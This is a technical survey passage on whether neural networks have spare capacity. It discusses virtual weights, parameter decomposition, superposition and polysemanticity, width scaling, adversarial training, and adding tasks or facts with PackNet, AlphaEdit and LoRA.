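Turner, Wu and Batson point out that no edit to the original parameters corresponds to deleting a virtual weight. The weight from "IN" to "utions", for example, is the dot product of the embedding of "IN" and the output vector for "utions", each a list of 256 parameters. The model puts the embedding into the running vector when it reads "IN". An experimenter could make the dot product zero by removing the embedding's component along the output vector. But the embedding helps determine about 82,000 virtual weights, including those from "IN" to every other output token and every feature, and most of them would change.

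The direct connections from tokens to output tokens form a table with 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million, entries. Because these connections pass through only 256 dimensions, about 2.0 million independent numbers determine the whole table, and the other 88% of the entries follow from those. Even if the network made full use of every parameter, training couldn't set most of the entries independently and could only limit the harm done by unwanted ones.

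The percentage also depends on how finely the researchers divide the model. A transcoder with twice as many features would add about 122 million virtual weights without changing the transformer's parameters. If most of the added weights were ineffective, the removable share would rise.

Counting helpful connections can instead make the transformer look overfull, because one parameter can serve many connections. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample would take 2.43% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters. Keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. Olah and colleagues give a simple example of a shared parameter, in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and a single weight of 2 doubles both, as the next step requires.

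The sample gives some reason to think that many of the weak connections are interference, since unused capacity would not affect the loss. If one scales the sample up to all 331 million virtual weights and assumes their separate effects add up, the harmful ones raise the loss by about 0.5 nats and the helpful ones lower it by about 6, compared with the model's loss of 3.38. Effects don't add up exactly, and random error in the estimates inflates the harmful total, so 0.5 is probably too high. But a model with plenty of room to keep its features apart should have much less interference than that.

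The transformer may still have had spare capacity. It had trained on only 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Virtual weights can't show whether it did, because a network would have many ineffective connections whether it had many spare parameters or none. Turner, Wu and Batson also suspect that a better choice of units would describe the same model with far fewer weights.

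Connections that normally have no effect may also matter on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network go wrong. An attacker can combine features that never occur together in ordinary data, and a connection like the one from "IN" to "utions" would then start to have an effect.

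### Splitting the real parameters

Measuring how much of the real network is in use requires parts that can be removed by editing its parameters. One option is to train a transformer with most of its weights fixed at zero, so that most connections are absent from the network itself. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that 12% to 31% of the weights in such a model can each be given a single short description of their function. But this training makes the model somewhat less capable, and almost no networks in use are built this way.

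Parameter decomposition treats all the parameters of an ordinary trained network as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors called components. Subtracting a component from the original vector gives another possible set of parameters for the same network.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first method of this type, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method aims for components that add up to the original parameters and are each as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed on any one input. A stored fact, such as that the sky is blue, may involve neurons in several layers and still correspond to a single direction in parameter space. Removing the parameters' component along that direction changes the output only on inputs that require the fact, whereas removing their component along a direction that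 is flat over all the data does not change the output on any input.

The method repeats three steps for each batch of inputs:

1. It estimates from gradients how much each component contributes to the output.
2. It runs the network with only the highest-scoring components, whose number the experimenter has chosen in advance.
3. It adjusts the components so that this reduced network gives the original output, while all the components together still add up to the original parameters.

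Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose workings they knew. In a network that represented five features in two dimensions, it found five components, one per feature. The components pointed in almost the same directions as the columns of W (cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11% too short. A standard matrix factorisation could have found at most two components.

Another toy network computes the function x + ReLU(x) separately for 100 inputs, using only 50 neurons. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions. When Braun and colleagues removed half of the components, the error rose only a little if they kept the ones for the active inputs, but a lot if the removed half included them. The separation wasn't perfect, since some components also computed part of a second function.

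If only one of the 100 inputs is active, the network needs about one in a hundred of its components. The others are not spare, because each is essential when its own input is active. A network can therefore use a small share of its components on a typical input and still have none that can be removed without harm.

This first method needed too much memory for larger networks, because each component is as large as the whole network. It also required a good guess at how many components to use for each input, and it relied on gradients, which often predict the effect of removing something poorly. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) dealt with these problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each of which responds to a single direction of the input and produces output along a single direction.

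A small auxiliary network predicts the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and penalises both high values of g and any resulting change in the output. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be scaled down by any amount or removed. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Some of the random mixtures remove only one, so the method counts both as necessary. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey applied the method only to toy models.

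### How much of a language model each token needs

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire extended the approach to a complete small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 24 weight matrices inside the layers, which hold about 28 million parameters, but not the embeddings. Besides random mixtures, they used adversarial ones, where an optimiser searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most, among those that the importance values permit.

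| Layer | Subcomponents provided | In use | Needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

A subcomponent counts as in use if its importance, averaged over the data, is above one millionth. The average token needs 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of those in use. Different tokens need different subcomponents, so this low percentage is no more evidence of spare capacity than the figure of one component in a hundred was in the toy network.

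The other 28,940 subcomponents, 74% of the total, are hardly ever needed. That share is not an estimate of the model's spare capacity either, because the researchers chose how many subcomponents to provide, and the unused ones were more than the decomposition needed. When they varied the number provided from half to four times the original, the number in use, counted by a slightly different criterion, stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000.

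The rank of the matrices is a better measure of unused capacity. Each layer has six matrices with a rank of at most 768, so an ordinary factorisation could need up to 4,608 pieces per layer. The second layer uses only 848. Its query matrix, which helps to determine which earlier tokens the layer attends to, uses 15 out of a possible 768. If the rest of that matrix could be removed, about 23,000 numbers would replace 590,000. That would be unused capacity, similar to the unused rank that Garg and colleagues found in vision transformers. Confirming this would require permanently deleting everything in the matrix that no token needs and measuring the loss.

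The losses that Bushnaq and colleagues measured are for temporary removals, with a different selection for each token.

| What remains | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 |
| Needed ones intact, others at random strength | 2.84 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 raises perplexity from 15.0 to 18.9, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The parts labelled unnecessary on each token therefore contribute a good deal together, and the figure of 205 is too low to keep the model's full performance.

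It looks lower still with a longer search for damaging combinations. After 20 search steps, the worst combination found of supposedly harmless removals produced a KL divergence of 0.83 nats from the original predictions. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2 nats, compared with 67.2 nats for setting all the model's weight matrices to zero.

Interference can produce damage of this sort even when the labels are right. Suppose 1,000 inactive mechanisms each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity at random. Their contributions mostly cancel, so the total is typically about 0.3. If an adversary removes only the negative ones, the total becomes about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues regard such mechanisms as slightly involved in the computation, but would still leave them out of a short description. They made the search use the same combination for a whole batch of 128 texts to keep it from exploiting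 this noise. The divergence of 40.2 arose under that restriction, so some of the labels are probably wrong as well.

The number of subcomponents a model seems to need can vary widely with the test, even for one prompt. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that give "her" a probability of 0.895 on their own, which makes all the others look unnecessary or even harmful. But when they kept those six and let the adversary weaken the others, the probability fell below 0.0005. When they required the selection to withstand such attacks, they had to keep 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. The six raise the score of "her" but don't suppress competing predictions from other parts of the model. When those parts are removed too, there are no competing predictions to suppress,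 so the subcomponents that normally suppress them seem to have no function.

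## Whether superposition shows that a network is full

The amount of harmful interference in the small transformer suggested that it had too few dimensions for its features. People often argue the same way about large models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, so features seem to share directions. Sharing causes interference, so training would presumably have kept the features apart if there had been enough dimensions. *Superposition Without Compression* (Butterworth, 2025) warns against treating polysemantic neurons as proof that a network has too few parameters.

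The argument is that mixed neurons imply overlapping directions, which imply more features than dimensions, which implies that the layer has no room left. Three small layers show how some of these can be true without the others.

| Layer | Neurons respond to several features | Directions overlap | More features than dimensions | Empty dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three neurons, two features at right angles but rotated away from the neurons | yes | no | no | 1 |
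| Three neurons, two features on one neuron with opposite signs | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Two neurons, five features pointing to the corners of a pentagon | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

### Mixed neurons without overlap

Suppose a layer with two coordinates represents one feature along (0.8, 0.6) and another along (−0.6, 0.8). Each coordinate changes with both features, so each looks polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, so a linear decoder can recover both features exactly. There is little reason for features in a transformer's running vector to line up with single coordinates, so mixed coordinates are to be expected there even without a shortage of dimensions. Testing whether features overlap requires finding their directions and comparing them.

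Researchers can also mistake one feature for two. A neuron that fires for both the lender and the riverside senses of "bank" may be responding to the word itself. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared how much the responding neurons overlap for one word used in two senses and for two words with the same meaning. The overlap was consistently larger for the shared word in models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The problem also affects sparse autoencoders, which are wider networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units at a time. Ideally each unit stands for one feature, but between 18% and 36% of the units blended different senses of a word.

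### Sharing a neuron while others are empty

Features can overlap even when every feature could have its own neuron. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity, and trace it to random starting weights combined with regularisation or noise in the neurons. An earlier post on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the regularisation case with a variant of the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. It has n features and m neurons, with m at least n, and it trains on inputs with exactly one active feature. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, the loss is

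Σᵢ [(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁],

where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the feature's weights. The loss is low when each direction has length 1, no two directions overlap positively and the weights are small. Since the ReLU removes negative overlaps, two features can share a neuron with opposite signs at no cost.

The penalty λ makes each feature settle on a single neuron. Up to a constant factor, training increases a weight of size |wᵢₖ| at the rate (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)|wᵢₖ|, while the penalty shrinks it at the fixed rate λ. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) grow and the rest shrink. As ‖wᵢ‖ approaches 1, this threshold rises until only one weight is left, usually the one that started largest.

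With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and the two features in a pair have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. In half of these collisions the two weights have opposite signs, and both features can stay. In the other half the weights have the same sign, and training pushes at least one of the features off the neuron. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about n²/(4m).

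Experiments with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons agreed with this formula, which gives 64 shared neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest. At the largest width, 4 neurons hold two features each, the other 248 features have a neuron each, and about 3,844 neurons hold no feature. The expected number of shared neurons falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 neurons.

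Sharing causes no errors in this model only because no two features are ever active together. If they sometimes were, sharing would cause errors, but training would only weakly favor separating rare features. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, the loss from sharing was 2p², or two in a million when each feature is active on one input in a thousand. The penalty would also work against separation, because moving one feature a small distance ε towards an empty neuron raises the penalty in proportion to ε but reduces the error on inputs where both features are active only in proportion to ε².

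A more serious limitation is that developers rarely use this kind of penalty. The post does not establish how much of the sharing in real networks is incidental, but it proposes a remedy that could also serve as a test. The remedy is to duplicate a shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. If each copy came to represent one of the two features, the sharing had not been necessary.

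Butterworth gives a reason to expect features to share neurons even without such a penalty. Only a tiny fraction of the parameter settings with low loss give each feature its own neuron, so training is unlikely to find one. Bushnaq objected in a comment that Butterworth's note treats polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing, and Butterworth accepted the correction. Many of the settings in which features share neurons are rotations of a setting in which each feature has its own, and the features in them do not overlap.

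A version of the argument applies to overlap if the network learns its decoder separately. Such a decoder can read two overlapping features exactly, as with the pair at 45°, and a right angle is only one of infinitely many angles that work. This version fails in toy models that read features back with the same matrix that stored them, because most overlaps then cause errors. Butterworth calls the note "very rough". Counting solutions also doesn't show which ones gradient descent reaches.

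### Full without superposition

A layer can also run out of room without any superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measure superposition by training a sparse autoencoder on a layer and computing each unit's share pᵢ of the total activation. The number of effective features is then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

If four features are equally active, F = 4. If one of them accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, F is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues count a layer as in superposition when F exceeds the layer's number of neurons.

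They applied this to small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, and compressed the running vector into fewer and fewer dimensions. The reversal networks had about 12 effective features and the sorting networks about 10. One reversal network started with 45 dimensions. Compressing below the number of effective features hurt performance and eventually destroyed it, and F never rose above the number of dimensions. At 12 dimensions, the reversal network therefore had no spare dimensions, even though it had no superposition. This is probably because these tasks use their features on nearly every input, so features that shared dimensions would constantly interfere.

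### What the effect of width shows

The strongest evidence that language models are short of dimensions is that their loss falls as they get wider. In the toy models of Liu and colleagues, the loss is inversely proportional to the width m when all features are in superposition. To compare this with real models, they measured the losses of the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families on four text collections and fitted

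L = C/m^α + L₀,

where L₀ covers the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. Published results for the Chinchilla models, another family, imply 0.88 ± 0.06. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width removes about 47% of the loss that depends on width, compared with 50% for an exponent of 1.

The fit is evidence against the idea that models store only their most frequent features and drop the rest. If they did, the loss would depend on the total frequency of the dropped features. When a feature's frequency falls as 1/rank^a, the loss would then fall roughly as 1/width^(a − 1). For tokens, a is close to 1, so extra width would hardly reduce the loss.

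Liu and colleagues measured overlaps only in each model's last matrix, the output head, with tokens as the features, and their toy model has no transformer layers. Real models usually get deeper as they get wider, so the fit doesn't show that width alone caused the improvement. They suggest that the part of the loss due to depth shrinks at a similar rate, but they didn't measure it separately.

Other explanations also predict an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which many parts of an oversized network do the same job with independent errors, so averaging over more parts reduces the loss in inverse proportion to width. In that model, extra width adds redundant copies to a network that already has enough dimensions, so the exponent alone can't show that language models are short of room.

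### How training changes the number of features

The number of features a network represents can change even when the data and the width stay the same, so superposition is not simply the result of a shortage of dimensions. Liu and colleagues changed this number by adjusting only the weight decay in toy models, which had 1,000 features to represent and 10 to 100 dimensions. With strong weight decay, the models represented roughly as many features as they had dimensions. When Liu and colleagues reversed the decay, so that it pushed every direction towards length 1, the models represented nearly all 1,000. At the same width, models with more superposition had lower loss, so the models that represented few features had room that training had failed to use.

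Bereska and colleagues found that dropout also reduced the number of effective features by up to half in small networks, with the sharpest drop in narrow ones. They suggest that each feature needs copies on several neurons to survive the random deactivation, which leaves room for fewer features. If so, dropout makes individual neurons more mixed while reducing superposition.

Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered inputs to the training examples, has less consistent effects. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used it on toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The resulting models represented fewer features per dimension than ordinary models trained on equally sparse data.

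Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, is indirect. Sparse autoencoders with the same number of active units rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and knew of no other explanation. But the activations of robust networks may vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap.

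*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examined which features disappear, using the same kind of toy model but multiplying 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of these levels. The 20 dimensions could therefore hold the weak features, but representing them was no longer worthwhile under attack.

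The set-up made this result very likely. An attack could change an input by roughly 1 (10% of the average input's length), while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. Still, the experiment shows that a network can leave features out for reasons other than lack of room.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can also increase the number of effective features. In image classifiers with two classes, the number rose to as much as double. With ten classes it often fell, by up to 60%. Narrow networks, with 8 hidden units, lost features on every task, while wide ones, with 512, gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features and late layers gained up to four times as many. The gain in the late layers vanished in a network a quarter as wide.

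The toy results can be reconciled with these. A toy model has to reproduce a fixed list of 100 features, so if it already represents all of them after ordinary training, adversarial training can only lower the count. A classifier has no fixed list of image properties to represent, so with spare width it can add some that are harder to attack. The two ResNet results are harder to compare because the papers used different datasets and different measures. On Bereska and colleagues' account, we would expect a loss of features on ImageNet because it has a thousand classes, and Gorton and Lewis report such a loss.

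If the pattern holds, we can judge a network's spare capacity better by whether it gains or loses features under adversarial training than by how many it has. But Bereska and colleagues report exceptions, such as two-class networks that sometimes ended up with fewer features than three-class ones. F also rises when existing features become more equally active, so a higher F doesn't always mean the network has gained features.

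Absolute feature counts depend heavily on the method. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 autoencoder units were active on some input, but the effective number of features was 5,600. When the sparsity penalty was too weak, the count kept growing as Bereska and colleagues enlarged the autoencoder, because the larger autoencoder split single features into several.

### The cost of one more feature

The original argument is right that if a layer has more features than dimensions, a linear decoder can read out a new feature only by reading the old ones less accurately. But the layer is full in a sense that matters for performance only if adding a feature would raise the total loss.

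Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, make a comparison like the one for two features in one dimension, but start with a layer in which each of m features has its own dimension. Each feature is active with probability p, and when active it has a random value between 0 and 2. At p = 0.005, storing one more feature opposite an existing one removes about 200 times as much error as it causes. Superposition therefore starts long before adding features stops reducing total error.

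Guo and colleagues also trained toy models with 10,000 equally frequent features, about 50 of them active at a time, and varied the width. Narrow models represented some features well and left out the rest, even though nothing distinguished the features in advance. Models above a critical width represented all the features. Models on both sides of that width had fewer dimensions than features.

Their approximations also show when another feature stops paying. Let r be the number of features represented. If there are many more features than dimensions and many more dimensions than active features, the squared error on each represented feature is about (2/3)p²(r/m) log(1/p), using natural logarithms. Leaving a rare feature out costs about (4/3)p. Adding a feature brings its own error and slightly increases the error on all the others, so the total cost is about (4/3)p²(r/m) log(1/p), twice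 the error on a single feature. The addition therefore lowers the total loss as long as

r/m < 1/(p log(1/p)).

At p = 0.005, the limit is about 38 features per dimension. A layer with 100 dimensions would be full at about 3,800 features and would leave out the other 6,200. A layer with 1,000 dimensions would also have far more features than dimensions, but it would not be full. It would hold all 10,000, and a further feature of the same frequency would add only about a quarter as much loss as it removed.

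The number of features per dimension doesn't show which case applies, because in the trained models it peaked around the critical width, so the same value can occur on either side. The effect of width on the loss is more informative. Below the critical width the loss fell slowly as the models got wider, and above it the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m. If superposition explains the exponent of 0.91, the toy model implies that language models are above the critical width and still have room, at least when tokens count as the features.

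Real features differ in frequency and importance, so a layer may have room for another common feature but not for another rare one. When Guo and colleagues made the frequencies unequal, the rarest features were the last to get a direction, and the critical width increased.

To test whether a trained model is full, one should therefore specify the new feature's frequency and importance, let the network readjust after the feature is added, and compare the total loss with the loss when the feature is left out. The total has to include the loss on the old features, since much of the harm from adding a feature falls on them. Varying the width gives a less direct test. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. Below a critical width, the networks' loss levelled off at a value that Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded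 features.

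## Whether new features or facts can be added without harm

The most direct test for spare capacity is to add something to a trained network and measure how its old abilities change. Researchers have done this with new tasks, new facts and more neurons. Some harm is likely in any layer that already has more features than dimensions. If a large addition does almost no harm, the network had room for it. But harm doesn't show that the network lacked room, because training on new material can damage old abilities even when there is plenty of spare capacity.

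### Packing tasks into freed weights

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, added tasks one at a time to VGG-16, the oversized image classifier that Han and colleagues had pruned. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet, they followed four steps:

1. Delete the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in every layer and briefly retrain the rest.
2. Freeze the surviving weights permanently.
3. Train the deleted weights on the next task, starting from zero. The frozen weights take part in the computation but don't change.
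4. Delete the smallest 75% of the newly trained weights, retrain and freeze the others, and go on to the next task.

A mask records which weights each task uses. When the network runs an old task, the mask switches off every weight added later, so new tasks can't harm old ones. Only the initial pruning can reduce accuracy on the original task. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified after an initial pruning of 75%, averaged over different orders of adding the three new tasks.

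| Task | New output layer only | All four tasks packed | Separate network per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4 | 30.9 | 28.4 |
| Bird species | 36.8 | 25.0 | 22.6 |
| Car models | 56.4 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Flower species | 20.5 | 9.8 | 8.7 |

Three tasks therefore fitted, with accuracy on each falling by one to two and a half percentage points. When the initial pruning removed 50% of the weights, ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but accuracy on the new tasks was slightly lower. The method also worked on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which are more compact, and raised their ImageNet errors by less than half a point.

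Later tasks did worse than earlier ones. After an initial pruning of 50%, the error on cars was 16.0% when cars came first, 18.3% when they came second and 19.9% when they came third. The network still had many free weights, about 67 million of its 134 million for the first new task and 37 million for the third. When cars came first, Mallya and Lazebnik could delete 90% of the newly trained weights, leaving fewer than 7 million, and the error was still only 17.8%. When cars came third, they kept more weights than that but had a higher error. The third task may have needed more free weights during training, or the frozen weights of unrelated tasks may have interfered with it.

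The location of the free weights also matters. When Mallya and Lazebnik deleted whole filters instead of single weights, nearly all the deleted filters came from the last, fully connected layers. The error on birds was then 35.7%, hardly better than with a new output layer alone. It was 24.2% when they freed single weights throughout the network.

PackNet shows that a network has spare parameters, but not that its layers can represent new features alongside the old ones. Each task's mask produces different activations, so the user has to choose a task before running the network. PackNet therefore doesn't meet Shi and colleagues' criterion of a single decoder for old and new features.

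### Changing a layer where old inputs don't reach

An alternative is to keep all the weights and change them only in directions that don't affect the layer's output on the old data. If a layer multiplies its input k by a matrix W, these are the changes Δ to W for which Δk = 0 on every old input, and they are the flat directions that come from linearly dependent activations. Researchers had already used them in continual learning, where a network learns tasks in sequence, before *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used them to edit facts in language models.

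They edit the matrix that maps a layer's feed-forward neurons back to the running vector. The neurons' activations for a subject and relation, such as the host city of the latest Olympics, serve as a key. The matrix turns this key into a value that leads to the answer. The projection works as follows:

1. Collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and discard those with eigenvalues above 0.01, which are the directions that the old facts use.
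3. Put the remaining eigenvectors into a matrix Û, form P = ÛÛᵀ, and apply ΔP to the weights in place of Δ.

If K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and desired values of the new facts, and K_p the keys of earlier edits, they choose the Δ that minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖².

The three terms fit the new facts, keep the change small and protect the earlier edits.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and every old key is a multiple of (1, 0). A new fact has the key (0.6, 0.8), and its output has to rise by 1. The smallest weight change that does this is (0.6, 0.8), but it also raises the output for (1, 0) by 0.6. A change confined to the unused direction has to be (0, 1.25), and it doesn't affect the outputs for the old keys. The more a new key resembles the old ones, the larger this confined change has to be. For the key (0.96, 0.28) it is (0, 3.57), and for (1, 0) no change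 in the unused direction works.

In Llama-3-8B, the edited matrix takes 14,336 inputs, so 100,000 varied keys will probably use every direction at least slightly. The discarded directions are the heavily used ones, and the rest are only lightly used. Each new fact with an independent key also takes up one direction, so a few thousand edits could use up a large share of them even though the facts contain very little information.

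Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, replacing true facts with false ones. The model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the edits. Its scores on six general language tests held steady up to 3,000 edits, whereas with earlier methods they were close to zero after 2,000. But the edits harmed closely related facts. On questions about those facts, the model gave the true answer the higher probability 67.9% of the time, down from 89.5% before the edits. Guessing would give 50%.

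Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results and extended the tests to 10,000 edits. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer to the old one.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
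| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

General abilities declined too. Several of Llama-3-8B's scores fell steadily after about 5,000 to 7,000 edits, and its MMLU score dropped from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the unused directions may have filled up. GPT-J's result is hard to reconcile with that, since a model with no room for 5,000 edits shouldn't be able to hold 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, and couldn't tell whether the editing or the published code caused this.

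The protection is also weaker in practice than in theory. *BetaEdit* (2026) measures how much the edits change the outputs for the preserved keys. This change should be zero, but it grew over 2,000 edits and was often larger than with an earlier method that lacks the projection, because the preserved keys also use directions that the projection doesn't discard. *EvoEdit* (2025) also points out that AlphaEdit computes P only once, although each edit adds a key that needs protection. Recomputing P as edits accumulated prevented the resulting drift over as many as 10,000 edits.

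### New facts in a small adapter

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the matrices. Each adapted matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices that together have far fewer entries than W. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) adapted the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the smallest possible version, in which B is a single column and A a single row.

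They wrote 21,036 questions from a public database and sorted them by whether the model always, sometimes or never answered them correctly across several prompts. They then trained adapters on 1 to 3,000 of the questions the model never got right and sorted all the questions again. They counted a question as worse if it dropped to a lower category and better if it rose to a higher one.

| New facts | Share learned | Share of questions worse | Share of questions better |
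|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.053 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.245 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.172 | 0.067 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.195 | 0.096 |
| 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.235 | 0.222 |

The adapter had room for all 3,000 facts. It has about 1.8 million parameters, which could hold about 3.5 million bits at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. The facts need 60,000 bits at a generous 20 bits each. This comparison is rough because, as *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) notes, nobody had measured whether an adapter stores as much per parameter as a full model. The frozen network limits what each of the adapter's parameters can change.

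A single new fact did some harm to old knowledge, and ten facts did slightly more harm than 3,000, so the harm doesn't start at a particular number of facts. Ten facts fit into one training batch, so the adapter trained on them received only about ten updates, compared with nearly 1,900 for the 3,000 facts. After training on the ten facts, the model gave fewer than half as many distinct answers as before, and it gave one of them, the French town of Alençon, 9,393 times. It also no longer declined to answer, while the original model had declined in about 15% of cases. A shortage of space can't explain this kind of damage from ten facts.

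When Pletenev and colleagues trained a model on 3,000 new facts, mixing in ten facts it already knew for each new one reduced the share of questions on which it got worse from 0.235 to 0.149. However, the model learned only 48% of the new facts in the same number of passes through the data. Adding paraphrases of the new questions helped the model learn them but didn't reduce forgetting with 3,000 new facts. Adding ten known facts or ten paraphrases for each new fact also lowered MMLU scores significantly. These comparisons used only one adapter size, so they don't show whether a larger adapter would do less harm.

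### Damage that more room would not prevent

The original PackNet experiments also tested a method called Learning without Forgetting, which helps show more clearly whether harm comes from a lack of room or from the training method. It trains all the weights on each new task while trying to keep the network's responses for the old tasks unchanged, using only images from the new task. After the same three tasks were added to the same kind of network, its error on ImageNet had risen from 28.4% to 39.2%, compared with 30.9% for PackNet. Its errors on all three new tasks were also higher than PackNet's, including 23.0% for cars. PackNet has the advantage of a different mask for each task, but the weights clearly had room for all four tasks, so most of the harm that Learning without Forgetting did to ImageNet came from how it used the weights.

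A method designed to use spare directions may succeed for another reason. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) re-examined AlphaEdit's projection on Llama-3-8B and found that it discards only a few dozen directions at the default cut-off. Switching the projection off barely changed the results in most of the settings they tried. Success depended on the term that keeps each update small. When they weakened that term enough, editing failed, whether or not nearly all directions were available.

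They then replaced the projection and AlphaEdit's size term with a plain penalty on the size of each weight's change. After 1,000 edits, the average of the three editing scores (new facts, paraphrases and related facts) was 87.7, the same as AlphaEdit's. Weighting the penalty by each weight's average squared gradient, so that sensitive weights moved less, raised the average to 88.8. Most of the gain came from related facts, where the score rose from 72.2 to 75.7.

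AlphaEdit's results therefore aren't good evidence that language models have thousands of unused directions. When Yang and colleagues lowered the cut-off to protect more directions, the edits damaged related facts less, but the model learned fewer of the new facts. The protected directions were also useful for the edits. We would expect this trade-off if old and new facts have to share directions, and it is better evidence of limited room than the decline after 5,000 edits.

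### What happens to the old features

A network can also lose old abilities while keeping most of the features behind them. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways learning a new task can damage a feature. The feature's vector can turn towards those of other features, so they overlap more. The vector can get shorter, so the layer represents the feature more weakly. Or the vector's direction can change while the weights that read it stay the same, so later layers misread a feature that is still there.

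Changing the weights that read a feature is enough to correct a misreading, but nothing later in the network can restore a feature that has faded to zero. A linear decoder can still read some overlapping features exactly, such as the earlier pair at 45°, so Masip and colleagues go too far when they also treat extra overlap as a permanent loss.

They analysed a small linear model in which feature i has activation fᵢ and direction φᵢ, and a readout w predicts the answer y as Σ fᵢ(w·φᵢ). With learning rate η, one step of training on a new task changes a feature's direction on average by

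Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ (w·φⱼ) E[fᵢfⱼ] − E[y fᵢ]) w.

If an old feature is never active in the new task, both averages are zero and its direction doesn't move. If the feature is active but irrelevant to the new answers, training tends to push its direction along w until the readout no longer responds to it. In a layer with 100 dimensions, one readout leaves 99 dimensions that the feature can still use. Ten independent readouts leave 90, and a hundred leave none, so the feature would have to vanish. The harm therefore depends on which features the tasks activate, how many readouts the new task adds, and how many dimensions are free.

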